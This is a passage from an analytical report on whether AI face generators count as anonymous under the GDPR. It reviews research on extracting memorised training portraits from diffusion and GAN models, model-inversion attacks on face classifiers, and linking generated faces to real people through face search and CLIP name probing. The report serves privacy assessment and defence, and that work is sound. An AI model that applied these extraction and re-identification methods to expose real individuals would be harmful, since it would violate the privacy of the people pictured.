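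The EDPB believes the known attacks are cheap to run, but finding the additional information can be expensive when it is scattered over many places. The EDPB expects AI to reduce this cost as well, at least for public sources. In the Greek scientist's case, somebody had to read the project descriptions. An AI agent could do that in minutes and then search the university's staff pages and the local newspapers.

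### Three ways to release the face generator

In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues compare ways an organisation can release data or a model. For models, they mainly distinguish handing over the weights, which recipients can copy and examine without limit, from answering queries, which leaves the provider in control. The table applies this distinction to the company's options.

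| | Internal use | Paid query service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Authorised staff and contractors, and anyone who obtains a leaked copy | Customers, who receive only pictures; staff still have the weights | Anyone |
| What they can do | Run and inspect the model, and compare its output with the training photographs if the company kept them | Send prompts within the company's limits, and keep or share the results | Copy, inspect and retrain the model, and run it without filters or limits |
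| Can the company withdraw access? | Yes, unless someone has taken a copy | Yes, but customers keep the pictures they already have | No |

Internal use is not necessarily the easiest case, even though it involves the fewest people. Like the SRB, the company holds the information needed to identify people. If the generator returns the portrait of the woman with the scarf, an employee can find the original in the training folder, perhaps with her name in the caption or the address of the page it came from. Deleting the folder would prevent this, but not other ways of identifying her. If the model had retained nothing about her, keeping the folder would not make the weights personal data, because nothing in them could be matched to her portrait.

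The company also has to allow for leaks. In one EDPB example, a research institute holding a table of patients has strong security but still counts hackers, accidental recipients and government authorities among the possible holders. It leaves out the patients' friends and relatives, who might recognise a record but are extremely unlikely to receive a leaked copy. This reasoning works for the institute because nobody else knows which patients are in the table. It is less convincing for portraits, because a hacker who has never met the woman could identify her if her picture is online with her name.

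Customers of the query service never receive the weights, so for them the assessment concerns the pictures they can obtain. The company can limit the number of pictures per account, reject prompts that contain names, and close the account of anyone who seems to be searching for training photographs. These restrictions on access can count in the company's favour if they work. But if a customer obtains the woman's portrait and can identify her, the picture is personal data for the customer and, by the Scania reasoning, for the company that supplied it. Even if no customer could do this, the company would still have to assess separately whether the weights on its own server are anonymous.

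Publishing a model gives access to nearly everyone on the EDPB's list of people who might identify someone, including colleagues, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals. The EDPB does not require an assessment of every group in every case, but a company that lets anyone download its model has little reason to leave any out. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice here. Some of these people would need no special technology. If the training captions included names, a colleague could type in the woman's name and see whether the face that appears is hers.

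The company also cannot undo publication. The EDPB points out that identification becomes easier over time and that anonymous data can become personal again, so it recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. If a new attack appears two years after the weights are published, anyone with a copy can use it, and a reassessment would come too late for the company to prevent this. With a query service, customers could not use the attack on the model if the company had already closed the service. The company should therefore demand a wider safety margin before publishing the weights than before offering a query service.

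### Is face search a means reasonably likely to be used?

A stranger who extracts the woman's portrait still has to find out who she is. Face-search services compare a picture with photographs collected from the web and return those that seem to show the same person. Whether the people who have the model can use these services and how accurate the services are with generated faces are separate questions.

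The best-documented service is Clearview AI, an American company that says it has more than 60 billion photographs, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. European regulators have repeatedly found its work unlawful, and BABL AI's *Noyb Files Criminal Complaint Against Clearview AI Over Mass Facial Recognition Violations* puts the fines at around €100 million. The fines do not seem to have stopped the company. Fortune (2024) reports that France fined Clearview again in 2023 for not paying its first fine of €20 million, and that the Dutch authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued.

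In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A complaint by a private group is only a request for prosecutors to act, although PPC Land's headline calls it "criminal charges". PPC Land quotes the head of the Dutch authority, who wanted to investigate whether Clearview's managers could be personally liable.

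Clearview's record is good evidence against a developer's claim that face search can be disregarded because it is illegal in Europe. The record includes the weak enforcement and repeated breaches that the EDPB says can rebut the assumption that people will obey the law. But a customer of the face generator probably could not get a Clearview account, because the company markets its tools mainly to law enforcement and told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigation services outside the EU.

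A foreign investigator could use face search, and could also obtain the model if its weights were public. The EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify people, and notes that the laws restraining domestic agencies may not restrain them. A company that publishes its weights would therefore find it hard to dismiss face search, at least for people whose photographs are on the open web.

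For internal use and the query service, more depends on face search services open to the general public. Websites such as PimEyes have offered face searches to ordinary users, and their operators' legal troubles do not necessarily make it illegal for a user to run a search. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which might cover someone looking up a neighbour. Before a release, the company can submit portraits of a few employees, with their permission, to whatever services the public can use that day and see whether the results lead to their names. If they do, the company should count face search as a means available to its customers. Even if they do not, an attacker who already suspects where the woman works can still compare her portrait with the staff page by eye.

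### The same face with two legal statuses

Suppose the generator has memorised the woman's portrait, and the company lends a copy of the weights to a laboratory that runs them on an isolated computer. The company can identify her from its training folder, so the weights are personal data for the company. The same weights may be anonymous for the laboratory if nobody there could find out who she is. In that case, she could ask the company to delete her data but would have no such right against the laboratory.

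The EDPS (2025) objected to this kind of result in its oral pleading in the SRB case. It argued that the comments were personal data because the SRB could, undisputedly, identify who had written them, and that this would remain true even if Deloitte could not obtain the key. The EDPB added that data would otherwise stop being personal when it left the controller, and that the recipient could then share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction, however great the risk to the people concerned.

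The CJEU replied that the legal test depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, and that the test would be pointless if the existence of a key anywhere were enough to make data personal. It added that an organisation that cannot identify people cannot be expected to carry out duties that require knowing who they are, such as informing them. It answered the worry about evasion by saying that the data counts as personal again as soon as the recipient passes it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it. So the laboratory could not publish the weights and call them anonymous because its own staff had never recognised anyone.

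The answer about evasion is the strongest of these. The answer about duties is only partly convincing for a memorised portrait. Without knowing the woman's name, the laboratory could not write to her, but it could still keep the file secure. If the weights are anonymous for the laboratory, though, the GDPR does not require it to secure the file. The draft Guidelines partly close this gap, because the company has to count hackers among the possible holders if the laboratory's security is poor.

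According to a commentary on the European Law Blog (2024), written before the SRB judgment, *OC v Commission* and a second judgment limited the relative approach. The Court has since confirmed that approach, but it kept the rule that other people's knowledge can count, which matters more for faces than for codes. Deloitte needed the SRB's database to link its codes to people, whereas anyone who knows the woman in a sharp portrait can recognise her. A model could therefore stop being anonymous for a laboratory that hired her cousin. The two holders could more easily reach different answers about a blurred face or a few seconds of an unfamiliar voice.

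## Singling out: recovering training faces from image generators

The company with the face generator can test for singling out by trying to extract a recognisable training face from the model. It first has to decide what counts as success, because a generator that produces millions of faces will sometimes produce one that resembles a real person by chance. Such a resemblance is not evidence that the model has retained anything about that person.

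### Allowing for luck

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) turns singling out into a mathematical test. The test uses a dataset of people drawn at random from a population, with one row per person. Some procedure turns the dataset into a release, such as a table without names or a set of averages. An attacker who sees only the release writes a description, called a predicate, that is either true or false of each person. The predicate isolates someone if it is true of exactly one row in the dataset.

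An attacker can sometimes manage this without looking at the release. Suppose the dataset covers 365 randomly chosen Americans and the attacker guesses "born on 15 March". The chance that exactly one of them fits is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

No procedure can prevent a lucky guess, so Cohen and Nissim compare an attacker's success rate with a baseline, the rate that luck alone would achieve. The baseline depends on the description's weight w, the probability that a random member of the population fits it. In a dataset of n people, a guess of weight w isolates someone, meaning it fits exactly one person, with probability n·w·(1 − w)^(n−1). This is about 37% when w is 1/n, and it falls towards zero as the description becomes more specific. Suppose an attacker produces descriptions as specific as "a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March", and they isolate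 someone one time in ten. That is less than 37%, but far more than luck would achieve with descriptions this specific. Cohen and Nissim call it predicate singling out when an attacker beats the baseline by a wide margin.

Cohen and Nissim's results contradict the 2014 Opinion's ratings of k-anonymity and differential privacy. K-anonymity coarsens a table, for instance by replacing birth dates with decades, until each person shares their combination of values with at least k − 1 others. The Working Party concluded that singling out was no longer a risk under k-anonymity, but said only that it "may not" be a risk under differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy prevents predicate singling out and that k-anonymity, under mild assumptions, does not.

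The attack on k-anonymity starts with a detailed description from the table that fits k people. If k is 10, the attacker adds a property that the table does not show and that one person in ten has, such as a birthday in a particular 36-day period. The longer description fits exactly one of the ten people about 39% of the time, and it is so specific that the baseline is close to zero.

Passing this test is necessary for anonymity but may not be enough, because the attacker in the test knows nothing beyond the release, whereas a colleague of the woman with the scarf knows her face. Cohen and Nissim also proved that anything computed from a release that passes will pass too, so if the weights passed, the company would not have to test every picture made with them. But they proved that two releases that pass separately can fail together, so the company would have to test an updated model together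 with the version already in circulation.

For a face generator, the description is "a person whose photograph looks like this". This description applies to the original photographs even though the release is a file of model weights, so the definition suits the functional reading of the criteria, which is based on what someone can extract. For a near-copy of the woman's portrait, the description's weight, meaning the chance that a random photograph would match it, is practically zero, so luck can't explain the match.

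Luck is harder to rule out when the generator returns a new picture of a face that resembles someone in the training data. Suppose the company checks its output with face recognition software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. With a million people in the training data, an invented face would match exactly one of them 37% of the time. So the company should run the same comparison against a million people who were not in the training data, and count only how many more matches the training data produces.

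### Generating many pictures and looking for repeats

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports the best-known extraction experiment. Each run of a diffusion model starts from different noise, so two runs with the same caption should give different pictures. If repeated runs give the same picture, the model has probably memorised it.

Their main target was Stable Diffusion, an open model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million captioned images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. Plain grey backgrounds could make different pictures look alike, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared two pictures by their worst-matching tile.

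Finally, they counted a flagged picture as extracted if its average pixel difference from a training image was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.) This gave 94 extracted images, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. They also ran smaller versions of the experiment on Imagen, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google had not made public, and on pictures unlike anything else in the training data.

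| Model | Training images targeted | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 | 0.03% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion. That is about 60 portraits, or roughly one for every 6,000 captions tried.

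These rates are out of date, since both models are from 2022, but they show how much the measured risk depends on whether one counts all generated pictures or only those from captions that worked. The experiment produced one distinct training image for every 1.6 million pictures generated. The rate for a successful caption matters more to the person in the photograph. For each such caption, at least 10 of 500 pictures were near-identical, so a user who typed it would get the training image at least once in every fifty attempts on average.

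The total of 109 is also an undercount for data protection purposes. The team searched only for the most duplicated images and counted only near-copies. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture of him. They did not count it because it was not close to any single training image, although he is just as identifiable in it as he would be in a copy.

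*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes an attack that matches the earlier one on Stable Diffusion with several orders of magnitude less computation. Some memorised pictures appear almost complete after a single denoising step, so the attack does not have to generate hundreds of finished pictures per caption. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4. He also found copies in which most of a picture is intact but one part varies, and newer systems still produced these even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data. A portrait with a new background would be a copy of this kind, and a comparison of whole pictures could easily miss it.

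### Faces that are not copies

Before diffusion models, the main face generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator never receives a photograph, only feedback from the discriminator. Nasr and colleagues suspected that this indirect training makes GANs memorise less. They took models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures of things such as cars and birds, and generated about a million pictures from each. Two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training pictures, while five GANs each reproduced between 49 and 150.

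A GAN can still reveal a training face without copying a photograph. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) describes a GAN trained on part of VGGFace2, a collection with many photographs of each person. Many of the faces it generated were clearly people from the training data in other poses. *GenEAva* (2025) calls this identity memorisation. Comparing pixels will not detect it, so testers have to compare embeddings. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) describes an exhaustive test that uses face recognition software to compute an embedding for each face, then compares every training face with every generated one. For the company's 5 million photographs and, say, 100,000 generated faces, that would be 500 billion comparisons, which is feasible because each one takes only a few hundred multiplications.

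Some evidence suggests that diffusion models retain faces better than backgrounds. *Model Will Tell* (2024) hid parts of photographs and had diffusion models fill them in. The models restored facial features but left hidden backgrounds blurry, which the paper interprets as a tendency to memorise identity. In one case a model replaced a person's sunglasses with eyes. But a model can do that if it has learned what faces generally look like, so this example is weak evidence that it memorised that person's eyes. The test needs the same comparison with a model that was not trained on the photograph.

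Veale and colleagues cited an early reconstruction of faces from a recognition system, and such attacks have since improved. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on face recognition classifiers trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. Given a picture, such a classifier outputs a probability for each of those people. The attacker has the classifier's weights and picks the name or number of one person as the target. The attacker trains a GAN on photographs of other people to produce realistic faces, then searches among those faces for one that the classifier assigns to the target with high probability.

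To check the results, Zhang and colleagues used a separate classifier that recognised real photographs of these people 96% of the time. It named the right person for 28% to 46% of the reconstructions, depending on the model attacked, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. It named the right person for none of the reconstructions made by an older method without the GAN. The more accurate of the attacked models were generally easier to attack, because a network must hold a lot of information about what someone looks like to recognise them reliably.

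A face recovered from an image generator is a likeness that matches no stored photograph, and it may have the right nose but the wrong hair. It still counts as singling out under Cohen and Nissim's definition if it picks out one person in the training data far more often than would happen by chance.

### Models fine-tuned on a few people, and video models

Many smaller models have only one person in their training data, rather than the millions in a large model's. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) describes DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning technique that teaches a model to show someone in new scenes from only three to five pictures of them. Such a model is not anonymous even if the person's own photographs never leak. *IDDM* (2026) considers a user who keeps the originals private but posts the generated pictures. A stranger with face recognition software may still identify the user from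 those pictures.

The original photographs can often be recovered as well, and these may show a home, a child or a hospital bed that the generated pictures do not. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with the public model it came from. Write ε̂₀ for the noise estimate of the original model and ε̂₁ for that of the fine-tuned one. At each denoising step the attacker uses

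ε̂ = ε̂₁ + (g − 1)(ε̂₁ − ε̂₀), with g greater than 1,

which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed and so pushes the picture towards the new training images. (A version for captioned models adds a small correction.) The attacker generates 50 pictures for each suspected training image, groups those that resemble one another, and keeps the most typical picture from each group.

Wu and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on four to six pictures of an object. From models fine-tuned with DreamBooth, they recovered 25% of the pictures under a strict standard of similarity and 45% under a looser one. From those fine-tuned with LoRA, a lighter technique that trains a small set of added weights, they recovered 4% and 18%. They also attacked ten models shared on the website Hugging Face, recovering 13% and 38% of the pictures from DreamBooth models and 2% and 11% from LoRA models. By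 default, the attacker has the training captions, but Wu and colleagues could partly recover those from the weights too.

The main tests used objects and artworks, so these percentages do not measure recovery rates for portraits. But fine-tuning on a few pictures of one face is similar to fine-tuning on a few pictures of one object, and the recovery rate was higher with fewer training images. Someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs of twenty colleagues and puts it online should expect some of the originals to be recoverable.

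Video generators also memorise training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) prompted four open models with the captions of the 500 most duplicated clips in a public training set of about 10 million videos. They counted a video as a copy if any frame closely matched a training frame, because one frame is enough to expose a person. By that measure, 18% of the videos from ModelScope and 20% from LaVie were copies, against about 4% from two versions of VideoCrafter. ModelScope also reproduced still images memorised by the image generator on which its developers had built it.

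Chen and colleagues measured copied movement separately. After excluding static shots and simple camera pans, they found that between 19% and 33% of the generated videos moved much like a training clip. People can be identified by the way they walk, so a video model could in principle reveal who someone is even if the face is different. However, the published examples show things like an aeroplane and a flag, and nobody has yet been identified from them.

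None of these experiments covers the newest commercial generators. The 2026 work on extraction still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images are public, so anyone can check a suspected copy. Google kept Imagen's training set private, and Nasr and colleagues could not publish the copies they found. The lack of published extractions from current closed models is therefore poor evidence that they memorise less.

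### When memorisation begins

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of memorisation. Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion occurred at least 100 times in its training set, although the search favoured repeated pictures. A hundred copies make up less than one in a million of the training images, and a press portrait or profile picture can easily appear that often on the web.

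Small collections and long training have the same effect. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on photographs of celebrities. By the end of training, 29.2% of the generated faces were copies when the collection held 10,000 photographs, compared with 98% when it held 1,000.

Theory now roughly explains when a diffusion model starts to copy its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026), found that a model begins to make good pictures after about the same training time however large the collection is. It begins to copy later, after a time that grows in proportion to the number of training images. A developer can stop training between these two points, when the model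 generates new pictures of good quality.

If each training step uses the same number of pictures, this means that copying begins once the model has trained on each picture a roughly fixed number of times. A portrait that appears 300 times in the company's collection would reach that number 300 times sooner than a portrait that appears once. This inference about repeated portraits goes beyond the theory, but it fits the results of the extraction experiments. The company could therefore stop training well before the model copies a typical photograph, but after it has started copying the woman's repeated portrait.

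Researchers disagree about whether models are more likely to memorise unusual pictures. The usual view is that they are, because a model learns common patterns first and then has to store the exceptions one by one. The three unusual images from Imagen support this, since each occurred only once in its training data. But Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that ordinary-looking faces were the first to reappear. They used the labels that come with the celebrity photographs, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", to estimate how common each combination was.

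Both findings may be right, because they come from different searches. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a photograph first appeared among 50,000 random outputs. A model that rarely generates bald women will rarely reproduce a memorised photograph of one in a random sample. But an attacker who enters an unusual picture's caption can retrieve that picture directly, so neither an ordinary nor a striking face gives much protection. Training with captions also seems to encourage copying, since models trained with text reproduce their training images much more often than models trained without it.

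Models also copy parts before they copy wholes. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues demonstrated this with strings of symbols built from known rules, where they could calculate how often a training fragment would turn up by coincidence. If that probability is P_fair and the model produces training fragments with probability P, the excess is

λ = (P − P_fair)/(1 − P_fair).

If coincidence would account for 20% (P_fair) and the model reaches 60%, λ is 0.5. In the experiments, λ rose before any complete copy appeared. Nobody can calculate P_fair as precisely for real faces, but a tester who finds no whole portraits should still look for partial copies, such as one person's distinctive tattoo on another person's neck.

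### Recognising a copy without the original

The claim that outsiders cannot find or recognise a copy of a training image is only partly true. A developer may defend it by arguing that the researchers had the training captions to search with and the training images to check against, and that an outsider has neither. How small the risk must be before it stops mattering is a separate, legal question.

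An outsider often does not need the exact caption to recover a training image. One of the portraits that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion shows the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. Its training caption was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", but her name alone was enough to retrieve it, and a name is usually where people start when they want to find out about somebody.

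Sharma and Martiniani used no captions. They start with an arbitrary picture or pure noise, add a set amount of noise, let the model remove it, and repeat this up to 10,000 times, each time starting from the last result. If they add too little noise, the picture decays into a blank or a simple pattern. With more noise, it changes from scene to scene and then gets stuck on one, sometimes for thousands of rounds. In Stable Diffusion, one run settled on a room with a yellow chair and later on another with a white sofa. A reverse image search, which finds web pages showing a similar picture, found both rooms in online shops that had used them to advertise many different artworks. The experiments took less than 1,000 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

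Without captions, the method mostly found rooms, products and logos, so it is not yet a way to collect portraits. It also requires control over how much noise the model adds and removes, which anyone with published weights has. A query service that lets customers upload a picture and choose how strongly to alter it may offer similar control.

The same method helps to tell a memorised portrait from an invented one. All five runs prompted with Lotz's name reached the same photograph. Sharma and Martiniani then removed the prompt, and four of the five runs stayed on her portrait for the remaining 1,000 rounds. When they tried "Abbey Road album cover", the model produced a scene in the right style but never settled on the real cover. The scene dissolved within a few rounds after they removed the prompt.

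An outsider can therefore look for several signs that an image is a copy. Repetition can be a reliable one. Nasr and colleagues ranked their 175 million pictures using only the pictures' similarity to one another, and the first 50 distinct images were all copies. Another sign is stability without the prompt. Stray details also help, such as half a watermark, which a model is unlikely to produce in the same place every time by chance. If the photograph is online, a reverse image search may confirm the copy, and putting a name to the face is then a question of linkability.

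A failed search is much less conclusive than a successful one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that extraction can produce only what a model has memorised, but need not produce all of it. The company can report that a particular attack with a particular number of captions found nothing, but a better attack may find something later.

An outsider would probably never notice some memorised portraits. Suppose a man's photograph appears once in the training data and nowhere on the web, and the generator reproduces it once in a billion images. A customer who saw it could not tell that the face was real, and so would not have singled the man out under the EDPB's draft. The company could still single him out by checking the image against its training data.

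## Linkability: matching a generated face to a real person

An extracted portrait shows what the woman with the scarf looks like. To identify her, a stranger has to connect the portrait with something else, such as a staff page, a social media profile or a caption. The No Linkage criterion covers such connections if they are certain or very likely. The EDPB expects data to meet this criterion if the information is not recorded elsewhere and is not correlated with similar information from other contexts. One of its examples is a bodily state that varies over time and is shared by many patients. A face is nearly the opposite, because it looks much the same in the woman's passport, her profile pictures and a cousin's wedding video.

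### How software compares two faces

Face recognition software first finds the face in a picture, then turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, often 512, called an embedding. Developers train the network on many photographs of each of thousands of people, adjusting its weights until pictures of the same person give similar embeddings and pictures of different people do not. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, and an embedding is useful only when compared with another.

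The usual score is the cosine similarity. If the software scales every embedding to length 1, the score for embeddings e and f is

s = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + eₙfₙ,

which lies between −1 and 1. With only two numbers per face, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the pictures probably show the same person. The embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) score 0, so they probably don't.

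The software reports a match if the score is above a threshold. According to NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, the system's owner sets this threshold to implement a policy. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. A higher threshold lowers this rate but makes the software miss more true matches. A score far below 1 can count as a match. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports that a threshold of about 0.23 gave the EdgeFace program a false match rate of one in a thousand.

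### What a match is worth in a large search

The false match rate applies to one comparison, but a search makes many. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one false match: 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of strangers in the collection. The average number of false matches is N·f. The table uses a rate of one in a million, which NIST also uses to compare programs.

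| Strangers searched | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (a staff page) | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Real collections can be even larger. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) gives the example of India's Aadhaar identity system, which has data on more than 1.4 billion people. At the same rate, a search of the whole system would return about 1,400 strangers.

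The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that the program compares the new face with each stored face separately, but NIST notes that a significant minority of search programs do not. Some of those programs keep the number of false matches constant as the collection grows. False match rates also vary with age, sex and country of birth, so the same search can return many more strangers for one woman than for another.

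Suppose a customer of the face generator extracts the woman's portrait and searches for a match among a billion faces. A list of a thousand strangers that may or may not include her does not identify her with high likelihood. He would look at the highest scores first, so his chances depend on what the generator has returned. A near-copy of an online photograph will score almost 1 against that photograph, which should come first however many faces he searches. A new picture of her in a different pose will score lower against her photographs, and her lookalikes may score higher than she does. The best lookalike scores also rise with the size of the collection because, as NIST points out, a larger collection contains more similar people.

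Checking the candidates by eye does not reliably solve this problem. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, studied a police procedure in which a witness looks for the culprit among six photographs. For each of eight men, they searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs for the stranger most similar to him, and put that stranger in a line-up with five less similar men. Participants had already seen photographs of the real man. When the collection was larger, they were more likely to identify someone wrongly, and more confident when they did.

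American police have arrested several innocent people after face recognition searches. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Indiana now forbids police from putting someone found through face recognition in a line-up unless there is other evidence against that person.

Other evidence can also turn a weak match into an identification. If a badge in the portrait shows that the woman works at a hospital with 2,000 staff, the customer can search only the hospital's website, where he should expect 0.002 false matches. A match there is almost certainly her if the clue is right. Knowing her sex and approximate age would help much less, since most of her lookalikes are also women of about forty. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a collection makes searches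 for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

The EDPB points out that someone may be able to draw an inference even from several possible matches, if most of them share an attribute. If the portrait could show either of two sisters who work at the same prison, the customer learns where the woman works without knowing which sister she is.

### Retained faces and lookalikes

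If the generator invented a face that happens to look like the woman's, a match with her staff page is not a link in the legal sense, because the picture was never a record of her. The company can investigate whether the face was invented by comparing its output with the training photographs. Researchers have made this comparison for synthetic face datasets, which are collections of generated portraits that developers use instead of real photographs to train face recognition software.

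In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Shahreza and Marcel searched six such datasets for people in the generators' training photographs. At a threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, almost every generated face matched some training photograph. This is less worrying than it sounds, because one of the training collections, CASIA-WebFace, has 494,000 photographs. At that rate, an invented face would match about 49 of them by chance.

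Shahreza and Marcel therefore inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset and reported only those that several observers agreed showed the same person. They left out young children because both software and people find their faces hard to tell apart. All six datasets still contained recognisable people from the training photographs, some of them in a new pose or different light. This included DCFace, whose developers had already removed generated pictures that were too similar to the training data. The study is good evidence that leaks occur, but it does not measure how often, and it relies on the observers' judgement to confirm a match.

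Borsukiewicz and colleagues repeated the automatic comparison on nine datasets with five recognition programs, at a false match rate of one in a thousand. When they averaged the programs' scores, every picture in the HyperFace dataset matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, which HyperFace's developers had not used. Only 9% matched somebody in CelebA, which the developers had used. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call matches with an unused collection "phantom leakage", although some of it could be real leakage, because the same celebrities appear in many collections. The results also varied widely between programs. For HyperFace and CelebA, one program matched 0.3% of the pictures and another matched 97%.

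They propose a different measure, the Scaled Overlap. For each generated face they find the most similar real face, and for each real face they find the most similar face of another real person. If S and R are the two similarity scores for a randomly chosen generated face and a randomly chosen real one,

Scaled Overlap = 100 × P(S > R).

A score of 50 means that generated faces are as close to real people as real people are to one another. A higher score indicates a leak. The score was calculated for single pictures and for whole identities, with each identity represented by the average embedding of all the pictures of the same real or invented person.

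| Generated dataset | Real collection | Single pictures | Whole identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| HyperFace | CASIA-WebFace (not used) | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The three datasets with leaks score much higher for identities than for pictures. A reviewer checking the pictures one by one for copies could easily miss this.

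CemiFace leaked the identities of people who were not in its generator's training data. Its developers trained the generator on CASIA-WebFace, but the identities they fed into it came from WebFace4M. Five of the 55 pictures of each invented person were copies of a real photograph. Even without these copies, the identity score against WebFace4M was 89. The score against CASIA-WebFace was only 44, so a developer who checked only the generator's own training photographs would have missed the leak. The face generator company should therefore also test against any photographs it used to steer the model or to train its other components.

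Scaled Overlap is an average, so a dataset can score low and still contain pictures of real people. Suppose the harmless pictures in a dataset score 10 and pictures of real people score 100. If 1% of the pictures show real people, the dataset scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9, which looks safe. A low score therefore cannot establish that the risk is insignificant for every individual. Borsukiewicz and colleagues themselves recommend direct comparison and manual checks for finding individual cases.

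They also counted how many different real people appeared among the ten closest matches for each generated picture. There were usually six to eight, and in most of the datasets a single person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of pictures. A face that resembles eight people about equally does not identify any of them. The company should look first at the few pictures whose closest matches are nearly all of one person.

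A company that trains its own generator can run a better test by holding some people back from the training data. Suppose it holds back 50,000 people at random, then compares 100,000 generated faces with them and with 50,000 people it trained on. If 40 generated faces match someone who was held back and 400 match someone from the training data, about 360 of the 400 matches, or 90%, are due to training. Both groups must come from the same collection. If the company trained on CASIA-WebFace and used CelebA for comparison, the HyperFace results suggest that it would see a large difference even if the generator had retained nobody.

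### Names learned from captions

Captions can link a generated face to a real person without a face search. If the training photographs were captioned with names, the model may have learned which name belongs to which face.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested this in CLIP, a type of model that turns pictures and text into embeddings, so that a photograph lies close to its caption. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text component to interpret prompts, though CLIP itself does not produce pictures. The team gave a CLIP model up to 30 photographs of a person and had it choose a name for each from a list of 1,000, repeating this with 21 phrasings such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model chose the right name most often with at least one phrasing, they concluded that its training data included captioned pictures of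 that person.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained models on 2.8 million captioned pictures plus photographs of 100 actors, and left out another 100 actors. With 75 training photographs per actor, the method detected more than 95% of those included and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. With ten photographs it still detected about two-thirds, and with one photograph about a quarter. In a model trained on 400 million pictures, it detected about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times. It wrongly flagged no one in that model, but only eight of the people tested were absent from the training data.

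CLIP can name a person only if the right name is on the list, so the method suits someone who already has a shortlist, such as a hospital's staff directory. Hintersdorf and colleagues put the chance of a lucky result with k photographs at (1/1,000)^k. That estimate is too low, because several photographs of the same face are not independent guesses. A model that wrongly associates one photograph with "Anna" is likely to do the same with the next.

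Drawing a person's face takes more information than picking their name from a list. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can draw a person's face from their name. They collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the obscure, and generated four pictures per name with each of four open models. They also invented a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a generator has not learned a face for a name, it tends to produce a plausible one based on the sex or origin the name suggests.

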